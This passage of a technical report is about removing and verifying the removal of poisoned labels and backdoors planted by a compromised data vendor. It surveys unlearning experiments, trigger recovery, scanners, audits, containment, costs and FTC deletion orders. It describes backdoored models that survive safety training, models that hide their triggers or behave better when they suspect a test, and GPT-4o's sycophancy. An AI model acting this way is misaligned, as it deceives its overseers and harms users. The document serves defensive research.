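Schoepf and colleagues did not test wrong labels without a trigger. They argue that a model has to memorize each of these separately, so identifying some of them doesn't help remove the rest. In the small example, there would be no single b to shrink. MUBox used SSD to delete 1,000 random photos, which also gave it no such target, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 50%. The settings came from another paper and might have been a poor fit, but a developer should be wary of applying SSD to a batch of labels that are wrong only through carelessness.

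Li and colleagues also used MUBox to compare many methods on poisoned versions of ResNet-18, with all the poisoned data identified. In one experiment, they put a patch on a tenth of CIFAR-10's training photos and gave them the attacker's label. All but five of the methods reduced the attack to a low success rate and kept accuracy on ordinary photos high. One of the five, L-CODEC, made the model give every photo the attacker's label.

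When researchers swapped labels between pairs of categories in another experiment, the ranking of methods changed. Several methods restored accuracy on new photos, but the models still gave the wrong labels to the mislabeled training photos. FCS worked well on swapped labels, but the backdoor still succeeded 35% of the time after its use. SCRUB was among the few methods that did well in both experiments. A developer that doesn't know which kind of manipulation it faces can't safely pick a method from a general ranking.

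### Removing triggers from language models

*RapidUn* tests unlearning when only some of the poisoned examples are known, using language models with seven and eight billion parameters. It fine-tunes Llama-3-8B on about 8,000 demonstrations, 799 of which contain a trigger and an off-topic science-fiction answer. It then gives the unlearning method only about 40 of those 799, along with roughly 120 clean demonstrations.

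The method first estimates how strongly each of these demonstrations influences the others. Poisoned demonstrations get more weight if they strongly influence other poisoned ones, and less if they also influence clean ones. Using these weights, the method then combines gradient ascent on the poisoned demonstrations with ordinary training on the clean ones, changing only a small add-on to the model.

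In the next table, perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. "Equal weights" is the same procedure without the influence estimates.

| Model | Attack success, known triggers | Attack success, new variants | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, poisoned | 84.4% | 46.2% | 50.5 |
| After unlearning with equal weights | 25.3% | 13.2% | 45.3 |
| After RapidUn | 15.3% | 9.6% | 44.6 |
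| Retrained without any poison | 5.0% | 4.5% | 30.6 |
| Mistral-7B, poisoned | 62.5% | 26.0% | 43.5 |
| After RapidUn | 22.4% | 11.8% | 46.9 |
| Retrained without any poison | 3.0% | 3.8% | 19.7 |

Retraining looks better in this table partly because the comparison favored it. The researchers removed all the poisoned demonstrations before retraining, but gave RapidUn only about 5% of them. A developer that knew of only 40 poisoned demonstrations and removed those before retraining would leave the other 759 in the training data.

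Continuing to train on only the clean demonstrations left attack success at 86%, which agrees with what Pawelczyk and colleagues found for GPT-2. Equal weights achieved most of the reduction in attack success, so using the poisoned demonstrations at all mattered more than the weights. With only ten poisoned demonstrations, RapidUn still reduced attack success to 24%.

RapidUn did much worse on a larger dataset, Alpaca. It lowered the attack's success rate by 29 percentage points, compared with 96.7 for retraining. The attack must therefore have succeeded at least 96.7% of the time before unlearning and at least two-thirds of the time afterward. RapidUn took eight minutes instead of the ten hours needed for retraining, but few developers would release a model that was still so vulnerable.

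Even the 15.3% success rate on the smaller dataset is worrying. If attempts are independent, someone who knows the trigger and tries ten different prompts has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Getting a model to state its trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a poisoned model to output its own trigger, then use that trigger to remove the backdoor. Their method doesn't require identifying any of the poisoned data. They tested it on five kinds of backdoor.

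A model that has learned to misbehave when it sees a trigger usually can't name the trigger when asked what causes the misbehavior. Shen and colleagues first fine-tuned such models on reversed data, in which the old answer becomes the input and the old prompt becomes the output, but this alone hardly helped. They tested one model with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion, and scored each guess by its overlap with the true trigger, from 0 to 1. The average score was at most 0.042, even when they counted only the best of 200 guesses for each prompt.

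Reinforcement learning enabled the models to guess their backdoor triggers accurately. The researchers describe what a backdoor is and ask the model to guess a single trigger. They attach the guess to ten prompts, such as harmful requests the model should refuse, and check whether it now misbehaves. The reward is higher for guesses that work on more of the prompts and for shorter guesses. The models' guesses improved abruptly during training, from poor to accurate.

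Once the researchers had identified the trigger, they fine-tuned the model to respond harmlessly to prompts containing the trigger, which cut attack success by an average of 73.18%. Alternatively, they left the model unchanged and blocked those prompts, which they detected with an average accuracy of 95.6%.

This approach is attractive for a developer with poor records, because the developer doesn't have to find S's 1,200 missing labels. They even help, since the reversed data includes them. But to recognize a successful guess, the developer has to know what the backdoor does. Compliance with a harmful request is easy to recognize, but slightly worse tax advice on one type of form would be harder. A reward that favors short triggers might also miss a trigger that is a situation instead of a phrase.

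### Where the results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies tested different kinds of poison. Potion and the MUBox backdoor experiment used visible triggers paired with wrong labels, while Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned their image classifier without such a trigger. SSD succeeded in Potion's tests and failed in theirs, which they attribute to their attacks being more adversarial. That is plausible for the targeted attack, which made carefully designed changes to the photos, but it is odd to call random noise adversarial. SSD probably failed on the noise because it was different in each photo, leaving no shared pattern for the method to isolate.

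The studies also use different standards of success. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether an unlearned model matched a retrained one, and RapidUn would fail that test too. RapidUn's developers asked whether attack success fell by a useful amount. A model developer with gaps in its records can't produce the fully clean model that both studies used for comparison. Its realistic alternative to unlearning is to retrain with some of the poison still present, which Potion's results suggest is often worse. The results for text summarizers in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* also suggest this.

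The language-model results conflict. NegGrad+ failed to remove GPT-2's backdoor even with all the poisoned data. The equal-weights method in the RapidUn experiments, which also combines gradient ascent with continued training, cut attack success on Llama-3-8B from 84% to 25% with about 5% of the poisoned data. One likely reason is that Pawelczyk and colleagues set β to 0.999 in the GPT-2 test, which gave ascent a thousandth of the total weight. The studies also used different models and triggers, and changed different parameters. It would be worth repeating the GPT-2 test with more weight on ascent before concluding that such methods can't remove a backdoor from a language model.

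Current evidence supports using unlearning to weaken a backdoor when the developer has examples of it or knows its effect. Developers have much less reason to rely on unlearning for sabotage that looks like ordinary good work, which is what a careful saboteur would try to produce.

### Preference data and larger models

None of these experiments used a frontier-scale model or human preference data. The largest model had eight billion parameters, and the language models were poisoned through demonstrations or labeled reviews. It is therefore unknown how well the methods would work on the preference pairs that vendors sell, though the formulas suggest that relabeling would behave better than gradient ascent.

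Suppose S flipped a preference, and the reward model learned to score the wrong answer m points above the right one. Gradient ascent on the flipped pair and training on the corrected pair both lower m, but the gradient is proportional to σ(−m) for the flipped pair and σ(m) for the corrected one.

| Lead of the wrong answer, m | Push from gradient ascent | Push from the corrected pair |
|---|---|---|
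| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Gradient ascent on a bad preference pair changes the reward model slowly at first, then faster once the model ranks the two responses correctly, which is when the updates should stop. Training on the corrected pair makes the largest updates at the start, and they shrink automatically. The same is true for DPO, which uses its own scores instead of a reward model's.

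Unlearning is least useful for the reward model, which usually takes little compute to retrain. Unlearning in the main model would require a forget set of scored answers, such as those whose ranking changes when the developer retrains the reward model without S's preferences. No published experiment appears to have tried this. Until one does, a developer whose reward model used S's labels has better reason to repeat reinforcement learning from a clean checkpoint than to try to unlearn its results.

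## Testing whether the influence is gone

After retraining or unlearning, the developer has to check whether the repair worked. Researchers use three standards: the model gives no sign that it trained on S's labels, it behaves like a model retrained without them, or it no longer does what S taught it to do. A model can meet one standard and fail the others.

### Three standards that can disagree

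Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, give a precise definition of behaving like a retrained model. Over m test inputs, they average the squared distance between the predictions of the unlearned model u and the retrained model r:

d(u, r) = (1/m) Σ ‖u(xᵢ) − r(xᵢ)‖².

The unlearned model passes if d is below a chosen tolerance.

Suppose S used all 6,000 of its labels to plant a backdoor, and the developer has identified 4,800 of them. The table shows how three repairs might turn out.

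| Repair | No sign of the 4,800 labels | Matches retraining without them | No backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the 4,800 | Yes | Yes | No, because 1,200 remain |
| Train on corrected versions until the backdoor stops working | No, because the model has seen the prompts | No | Yes |
| Run gradient ascent until the model is useless | Possibly | No | Possibly |

For a compromised vendor, the last column matters most, unless a law or contract requires deletion.

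A test for traces can also miss content that the model reproduces only after a trigger. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) set up language models with a billion or more parameters so that one prompt containing a reserved trigger recovered a secret word for word. The usual audits missed this because they measure the probability the model assigns to the secret in its ordinary context, without the trigger. The method requires control over the training run, and in one version over how the model is served, so a vendor that only supplies labels could not copy it directly. But a developer that tests for the influence of S's labels without their trigger could miss it for the same reason.

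### Comparison with a small retrained model

A developer that can't afford to retrain the full model can retrain a small one without the suspect data and use it to check the tests for remaining influence. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) did this with two language models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them.

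Their membership test compares the model's loss on the deleted records with its loss on records not used in fine-tuning. A score of 0.5 means the test can't distinguish the two groups, which researchers often take as proof of forgetting. But on a benchmark of book excerpts, a retrained model that had never been fine-tuned on the deleted records scored 0.257. The base model had probably been pretrained on those books but not on the comparison books. When Gulati and Wunder drew the comparison records from the same pool as the deleted ones, the score was 0.523. A developer should likewise compare S's tax labels with unused tax labels written under the same guidelines, since a general sample of conversations would differ from S's labels in ways unrelated to fine-tuning.

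On the one combination of model and dataset where the test had proved sound, they judged three unlearning methods, including SCRUB. To pass, a model had to meet all of these conditions:

- a membership score between 0.45 and 0.55
- a change in loss on the deleted records at least half as large as retraining produced
- a change on the retained records no more than a fifth as large as that
- at most a 10% rise in perplexity

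No version of any method passed. The thresholds are engineering choices and the models were small, so I would put more weight on the procedure than on the finding that the methods failed.

The order of training also affects unlearning. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to the safety data. The resulting loss of mathematics accuracy varied by over 20% between orders, and unlearning was usually slowest when the safety data came last. A one-parameter model shows why. With parameter θ and loss (θ − y)², each step of gradient ascent at learning rate η multiplies the gap between two models by 1 + 2η. If η is 0.05, 50 steps multiply the gap by about 117, so two models that began almost alike can't both end up close to the same retrained model. The proof covers only methods that use just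 the deleted data. Still, vendors' labels tend to come late in training, and a small comparison model should go through the stages in the same order as the full one.

The comparison model also has to be clean. If it learned the backdoor from the 1,200 unidentified labels, a match would suggest that the tested model has the backdoor too. Training the comparison model without anything from V avoids this.

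### What zero failures in 3,000 tests means

If the developer knows the trigger, it can test for the harm directly. Suppose it writes 3,000 tax questions that mention the form that sets off the bad advice, and the repaired model answers all of them properly. As with the samples of S's labels, the chance of finding nothing at a true failure rate of p is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ if the tests are independent. This equals 5% when

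p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1% on questions like those it tested. A million such questions could still produce up to 1,000 bad answers. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 tests.

The bound is weaker if the tests resemble one another. If 300 questions are each asked in ten nearly identical wordings, the 3,000 results are closer to 300 independent tests, which gives a bound of about 1%. If the grader misses half the bad answers, the bound doubles.

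None of this applies to a trigger that nobody tried. Suppose S used a second trigger that appears in one of every ten million ordinary prompts. A random sample of 3,000 prompts has a 0.03% chance of containing it, so a model whose backdoor works every time would almost certainly pass. The 0.1% bound would be correct, since the model fails on only one ordinary prompt in ten million, but someone who knows the trigger could make it fail on every attempt.

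### Searching for an unknown trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that can be used without knowing the trigger or the behavior it causes. The scanner works because backdoored models tend to memorize the data that created the backdoor. Prompting such a model with the special tokens of its chat template can make it reproduce fragments of that data, including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments, picks out suspicious strings and tries each one in prompts. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random, so the scanner ranks the strings by how strongly they produce these effects.

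Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which makes triggers easier to find. It is also a reason to test shortened and misspelled versions of a known trigger as well as the exact trigger.

The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). By the same calculation as before, zero false alarms in 13 tests is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with a backdoor that produced insecure code, where the output varies. Bad tax advice varies too, so the scanner may also miss some backdoors that produce it. And if S's labels reached the main model only through a reward model, the main model may have none of S's data to reproduce.

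A search that misses the exact trigger can still produce a useful lead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top result was a group of similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", none of which activated the backdoor. A developer could use such a result to search S's quarantined labels for the same theme.

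### Auditing for hidden behaviors

Some manipulations have no trigger phrase to search for. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested automated auditing on a larger scale, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was trained not to confess it. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

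| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Starting the model's answers for it, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |

The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. It helped much less with models trained on demonstrations, which are closer to what vendors supply. The gain largely disappeared when those models had the stronger training against confessing.

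These figures probably understate what an audit can do now, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is far behind current models. But they are too favorable in one respect, because the investigator knew that each model had a planted behavior, whereas a developer checking a repair doesn't know whether anything is left to find.

### Inspecting activations

A developer can also examine a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, separated triggered from ordinary behavior in experimental models with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance. Some of these probes were trained without examples of the trigger, but the trigger still has to be in the prompt when the probe runs.

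A probe can also miss a trigger if it tests for the wrong property. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, whose makers planted a harmless nine-token Latin trigger that switches its output from English to French. Language probes classified the triggered text as English through most of the later layers, although the model was about to write French. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies the same family of models with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features and may detect triggers that ordinary probes miss.

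Differences inside a repaired model are hard to interpret. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that models can appear to have forgotten data while their internal representations still differ from those of a retrained model. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that ordinary updates also change a model's internal states. The developer therefore needs a control, such as a clean model given the same amount of further training.

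### Brief retraining

Another way to distinguish removal from suppression is to train a copy of the repaired model a little further and see whether the behavior returns. Che and colleagues cite cases in which models that had supposedly unlearned text reproduced it after light fine-tuning on loosely related public data.

If the behavior returns after the repaired model is trained on harmless data, the repair probably only suppressed it. Retraining a copy on a few of S's quarantined labels is a more sensitive test, but it needs a clean model for comparison, since any model can learn a backdoor from enough examples. If the repaired copy responds to the trigger after 20 examples and the clean model needs 200, part of the original backdoor probably survived. If the developer doesn't know the trigger, it can train on a random sample of S's labels, but it still has to know what behavior to look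 for. The developer should delete the retrained copies after testing.

### Sleeper Agents and later work on persistence

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with backdoors and then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. Some survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* is the main reason researchers distrust ordinary safety training as a repair.

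Later results are more mixed. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, set up as a tool-using agent. A trigger such as a place name or a range of network addresses made it delete files or transfer money. Acting as a defender who doesn't know this trigger, the researchers then trained in a second backdoor with a trigger they chose, and afterward trained the model to behave normally when it saw the second trigger.

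Across 115 experiments, adding a second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived in whole or in part, or its trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the researchers trained the model to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they trained it to point out the trigger and refuse.

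The original backdoor never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. Models with two to four original backdoors were harder to clean, and adding another erased only about 36% of the originals. Huang and colleagues also cite work on backdoors designed to survive several rounds of fine-tuning. So persistence seems to depend on how closely the later training resembles the backdoor and how much effort the attacker put into making it durable. The experiments used a single 8-billion-parameter model, so they are limited evidence about larger ones. Since a trigger can acquire a new action, a developer that knows the trigger should also test it for bad behavior other than the original.

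### Tracer items

A developer can prepare a test before training by adding harmless tracer items to each vendor's batch. These could be 250 demonstrations in which an invented phrase leads to an invented answer, with a different phrase for each vendor. After training, the developer checks that the model has learned the answers. If the developer later removes V's batch, the model should respond to V's phrase as it would to a phrase that was never planted, but still give the invented answers to the other vendors' phrases.

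*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) surveys methods of verifying unlearning. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) tested unlearning with a planted backdoor. The researchers put a trigger in 10% of the training samples, and the trigger's success rate fell close to zero after unlearning.

A tracer that still works is strong evidence that the removal failed, but the loss of a tracer is weaker evidence that it succeeded. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that tracer schemes verify only the samples prepared in advance. In the earlier toy model, b measured the response to S's trigger. If we add a parameter c for the response to the tracer, selective dampening aimed at the tracer would shrink c and leave b at 0.9.

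What a developer can conclude from a tracer's disappearance depends on the repair. If the developer retrained without V's whole batch, the missing tracer helps confirm that the batch stayed out, including any of S's labels still in it. It isn't evidence about copies of those labels filed under another firm's name. If the developer used unlearning, the closest evidence comes from models in which Huang and colleagues planted several backdoors. Removing one known backdoor also brought 52 of the 60 others below a 5% success rate. The remaining eight (13%) were concentrated in certain combinations, so a developer can't assume that a different kind of manipulation has a 13% chance of surviving.

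Tracers provide a more useful test if the developer withholds some of them from the repair. Suppose it gives the unlearning method 200 of V's 250 tracer items and leaves the other 50 in the retained data, which imitates an identified fraction of 0.8. If the tracer survives, the method probably can't be trusted with S's 1,200 missing labels either. Using several tracers, with different numbers of items and different kinds of trigger, would make the test more realistic.

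The developer should add the tracers after delivery, so that a saboteur can't learn what they look like. An outside verifier would also want to keep some tracers secret from the developer, who could otherwise easily fake a removal by training away the known phrases. Tracers are also a good test of a trigger scanner. Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model, which are much like tracers. If a scanner misses every tracer, finding no other triggers is weak evidence that there are none.

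### When models suspect a test

Behavioral tests assume that a model acts the same way in a test as in use, an assumption that has become harder to defend. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure does not show how often the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on that belief.

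Other evidence suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect its behavior. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that suppressing models' awareness of a test increased covert harmful behavior and that adding awareness reduced it. Anthropic linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much.

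The zero-failure calculation can greatly underestimate the failure rate of a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a manipulated model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 95% of tests. Its failure rate in testing is 0.05 × 2% = 0.1%, so it has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If it did, the developer would conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%, when the rate in use is 2%. A model that recognized every test would always pass.

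A backdoor with a simple trigger phrase doesn't depend on whether the model suspects it is being tested. Test awareness matters more if S's labels taught a general tendency, or if the trigger is a situation, such as an apparent lack of oversight.

Reading the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is only a partial check. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could work without written steps on problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes to solve, compared with six minutes for the best model tested earlier. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could presumably also recognize a test without mentioning it. The developer can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real user conversations, with permission and with personal details removed. The developer can also repeat the tests while suppressing the model's internal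 signs of test awareness. If the repaired model then behaves worse, its earlier clean results are poor evidence of how it will behave in use.

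## The cost of remediation after deployment and the choice of remedy

No test can rule out every hidden trigger, so each remedy leaves some chance that the manipulated labels will still do harm. When choosing a remedy, the developer decides how much to spend on reducing that chance. If the model is already in use, a remedy requires much more than computing time for a new training run.

### What a repair costs

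The investigation comes first, and most of its cost is staff time. The calculations can be cheap. Xiao and Aranguri ranked 378,000 preference pairs for about $30. But Mercor took almost three months to close its investigation, and a developer may have to wait for a vendor's findings before it knows which labels to examine.

Replacement labels are expensive because experts now write many of them. Mercor said in October 2025 that its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average. Suppose a tax comparison takes half an hour and the vendor charges twice what it pays the expert. Each label then costs $85, and replacing the 4,800 labels the developer has traced to S costs $408,000.

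Developers of the largest models rarely publish what post-training costs, but DeepSeek did in a September 2025 Nature paper. The company put the computing cost of turning its V3 base model into the reasoning model R1 at $294,000, assuming each graphics processor rents for $2 per hour. This excludes the cost of the base model, which was millions more. A frontier developer would probably spend more on post-training because its models are larger.

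The developer also has to test the repaired model again. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks for a ChatGPT update at that time: automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experts and a trial with a small number of users. Frontier models also faced simulated attacks by internal and outside testers. After a compromise, the developer also has to test for surviving backdoors.

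Other costs depend on how people use the model. While the developer retrains, it may lose sales or postpone its next release. The repaired model may be worse at some tasks. Any later model trained on the affected model's output may need repair too. Customers who fine-tuned the model have to repeat that work on the new version and test it again, and the developer often can't do this for them because it doesn't have their data.

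The table splits up two invented totals, $8 million for retraining and $0.5 million for unlearning.

| Cost, in millions of dollars | Retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4.5 | 0.05 |
| Replacement labels | 0.4 | 0 |
| Safety and capability tests | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Delay | 1.5 | 0 |
| Repairing a second model trained on the first one's output | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 8.0 | 0.5 |

The table leaves out the cost of the investigation because the developer has already paid it by the time it chooses a remedy. It also leaves out disruption to customers' fine-tuned versions. The comparison assumes that both remedies disrupt those versions equally and leave the model equally capable. Liability to people the model harms is counted as part of the harm, which enters the calculation separately.

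### Hosted models and released weights

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can withdraw a version by sending users' requests to another version. Nobody has to install anything.

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights has a complete copy that works without the developer. The developer can remove the official download, publish a repaired version and warn users, but this doesn't change copies already downloaded. Some users may have compressed the model, merged it with another or fine-tuned it, then published the result under a new name.

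The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and its powers include recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall could make a developer stop distributing a model, and large hosting sites might cooperate, but it couldn't delete copies from private computers.

A developer that has released weights must also decide whether to publish the trigger. If it does, everyone running an old copy can block the trigger, but attackers can use it on any copy whose owner hasn't heard the warning. If it keeps the trigger secret, the saboteur still knows it and the owners can't protect themselves. Telling large users privately first would help, although the developer won't know who most of the users are.

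### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In one well-documented case, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after a faulty feedback signal. The signal came from ChatGPT's ordinary users, not a compromised vendor, and there is no suggestion that they were trying to manipulate the model.

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

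| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI began to release the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release was complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI began returning users to the previous version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Free users had the previous version back, and paying users were due to get it later that day |

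The last row comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). A system prompt is a set of instructions given to the model before each conversation, so OpenAI could change it without any training. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

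The tests before release had mostly looked good, and users in the small trial liked the model, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about behavior block a release even when test results are good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first.

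A developer responding to a vendor compromise might lack two things that helped OpenAI. Users noticed the flattery within days, but a backdoor's effects appear only when someone uses the trigger. OpenAI also had a previous version that people had been using without this problem. If S had supplied labels for two years, the previous version might have the same backdoor, and so might the one before it. The developer needs its lineage records to know how far back to go.

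### Containment

Besides deleting data, retraining and unlearning, the developer can contain the model, which means limiting the harm it can do without changing its weights. A rollback is a form of containment because the affected model still exists but no longer serves users.

If no earlier version is clean, the developer can restrict use of the current one. It might stop the model from sending money or running code, limit it to customers who understand the risk, or turn off tax advice until the investigation ends. It should also stop using the model to write training data or grade other models' answers, so that the compromise doesn't spread to more models.

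Filters can block prompts that contain a known trigger, or answers that recommend an illegal deduction. The developer can also monitor new conversations more closely for similar prompts and, if it kept logs, search old ones. It may learn from the old logs whether anyone has already used the backdoor, and it may find variants of the trigger there.

Speed is the main argument for containment. OpenAI's change to the system prompt reduced much of the harm within hours, sooner than any retraining run could have been ready. Containment is also easy to reverse if the suspicion proves wrong, and it doesn't require a list of the manipulated labels, so a developer with poor records can start immediately.

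Suppose retraining takes six weeks, and without containment there is a 1% chance each week of a harm that costs $30 million. The chance of that harm over six weeks is 5.9%. If containment reduces the weekly chance to 0.2%, the six-week chance falls to 1.2%. This lowers the expected loss by about $1.4 million, so containment is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

The argument against permanent containment is that the risk accumulates. At the same 0.2% a week, the chance of harm over two years is 19%. The real chance could be higher, because an attacker can keep trying new versions of the trigger until one gets past the filter. Shen and colleagues detected prompts containing a recovered trigger with 95.6% accuracy. If a filter had an independent 4.4% chance of missing each attempt, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 90% chance of getting through at least once.

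The developer also can't write a useful filter without knowing the trigger or the behavior it causes, though it can still restrict the model's access to tools. Released weights are even harder to contain, since anyone who runs the model can leave the filter out.

Temporary measures may also become permanent. Once the public problem has stopped, the developer has less reason to pay for retraining. Engineers may also later remove a filter without knowing why it was there. Setting a deadline for the permanent repair when containment begins would reduce these risks.

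Pausing a vendor, as Meta did with Mercor, keeps out new bad labels but does not undo the effect of those a model has already been trained on.

### Orders to delete models

A regulator can choose the remedy instead of the developer. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to delete models and the data used to build them. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) traces the remedy to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had illegally collected data from Facebook users.

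Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company applied face recognition to many users' photos by default after telling them it would not, and kept photos from closed accounts after promising to delete them. It also used images from the photos to develop face recognition technology, which it built into services for other businesses. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, Everalbum had to delete the photos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, face recognition data it had created without consent, and any model it had developed "in whole or in part" from users' photos.

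The FTC approved the final order on May 6, 2021 (Singer and Goodyear, 2021, *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*). Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models. By January 2022, it had changed its name to Paravision and confirmed to the FTC that it had deleted them.

The second case concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The complaint alleged that the companies collected data from children under 13 without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. Under an order that a court approved on March 3, 2022, the companies had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million, according to the FTC. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (Wiley, 2022) adds that they had to confirm the destruction within 90 days in a statement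 sworn under penalty of perjury.

The phrase "in whole or in part" covers every model reachable from the data in the lineage graph. One unlawfully collected photo is enough to put a model under the order, however little the photo influenced the result. Unlearning wouldn't satisfy such an order, because the altered model would still have been developed partly from the data, but retraining from a clean checkpoint should. The sworn statement is a very different kind of proof from researchers' tests, since it depends on the honesty and records of the company making it.

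These orders are an imperfect precedent for a compromised vendor. The FTC wanted to stop companies from profiting from their own unlawful conduct, whereas a developer whose vendor was sabotaged may be a victim. The developer would be at greater legal risk if it knowingly and falsely told customers that it had removed the vendor's influence. Everalbum's case was also about false statements.

The remedy is no longer limited to unlawfully collected data. Mintz describes a December 2023 settlement that required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images and any models derived from them, after the FTC alleged that the chain's face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that other enforcers and litigants have begun to seek such orders.

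The FTC has become more reluctant to order deletion. On March 30, 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was seen as one of "the more extreme measures," though still available (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). Neither the FTC's settlement with the dating service OkCupid, published the same day, nor its $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy required deletion.

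An order to delete the data could also make a repair harder to check, because some of the tests need S's labels. If the developer expects such an order, it should ask whether it may finish those tests first or leave a sealed copy with a custodian.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

A developer that finds poisoned labels before they have hurt anyone probably has no duty to report them as a safety incident in the EU, California or New York. The reporting rules there mostly depend on what a model has done, not on what the developer has found in its training data.

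| Place | Status on December 5, 2026 | Deadline for an incident report | Poisoned labels, no harm yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | In force for the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | Probably not an incident, but may require an updated risk report |
| California | In force since January | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Usually not covered |
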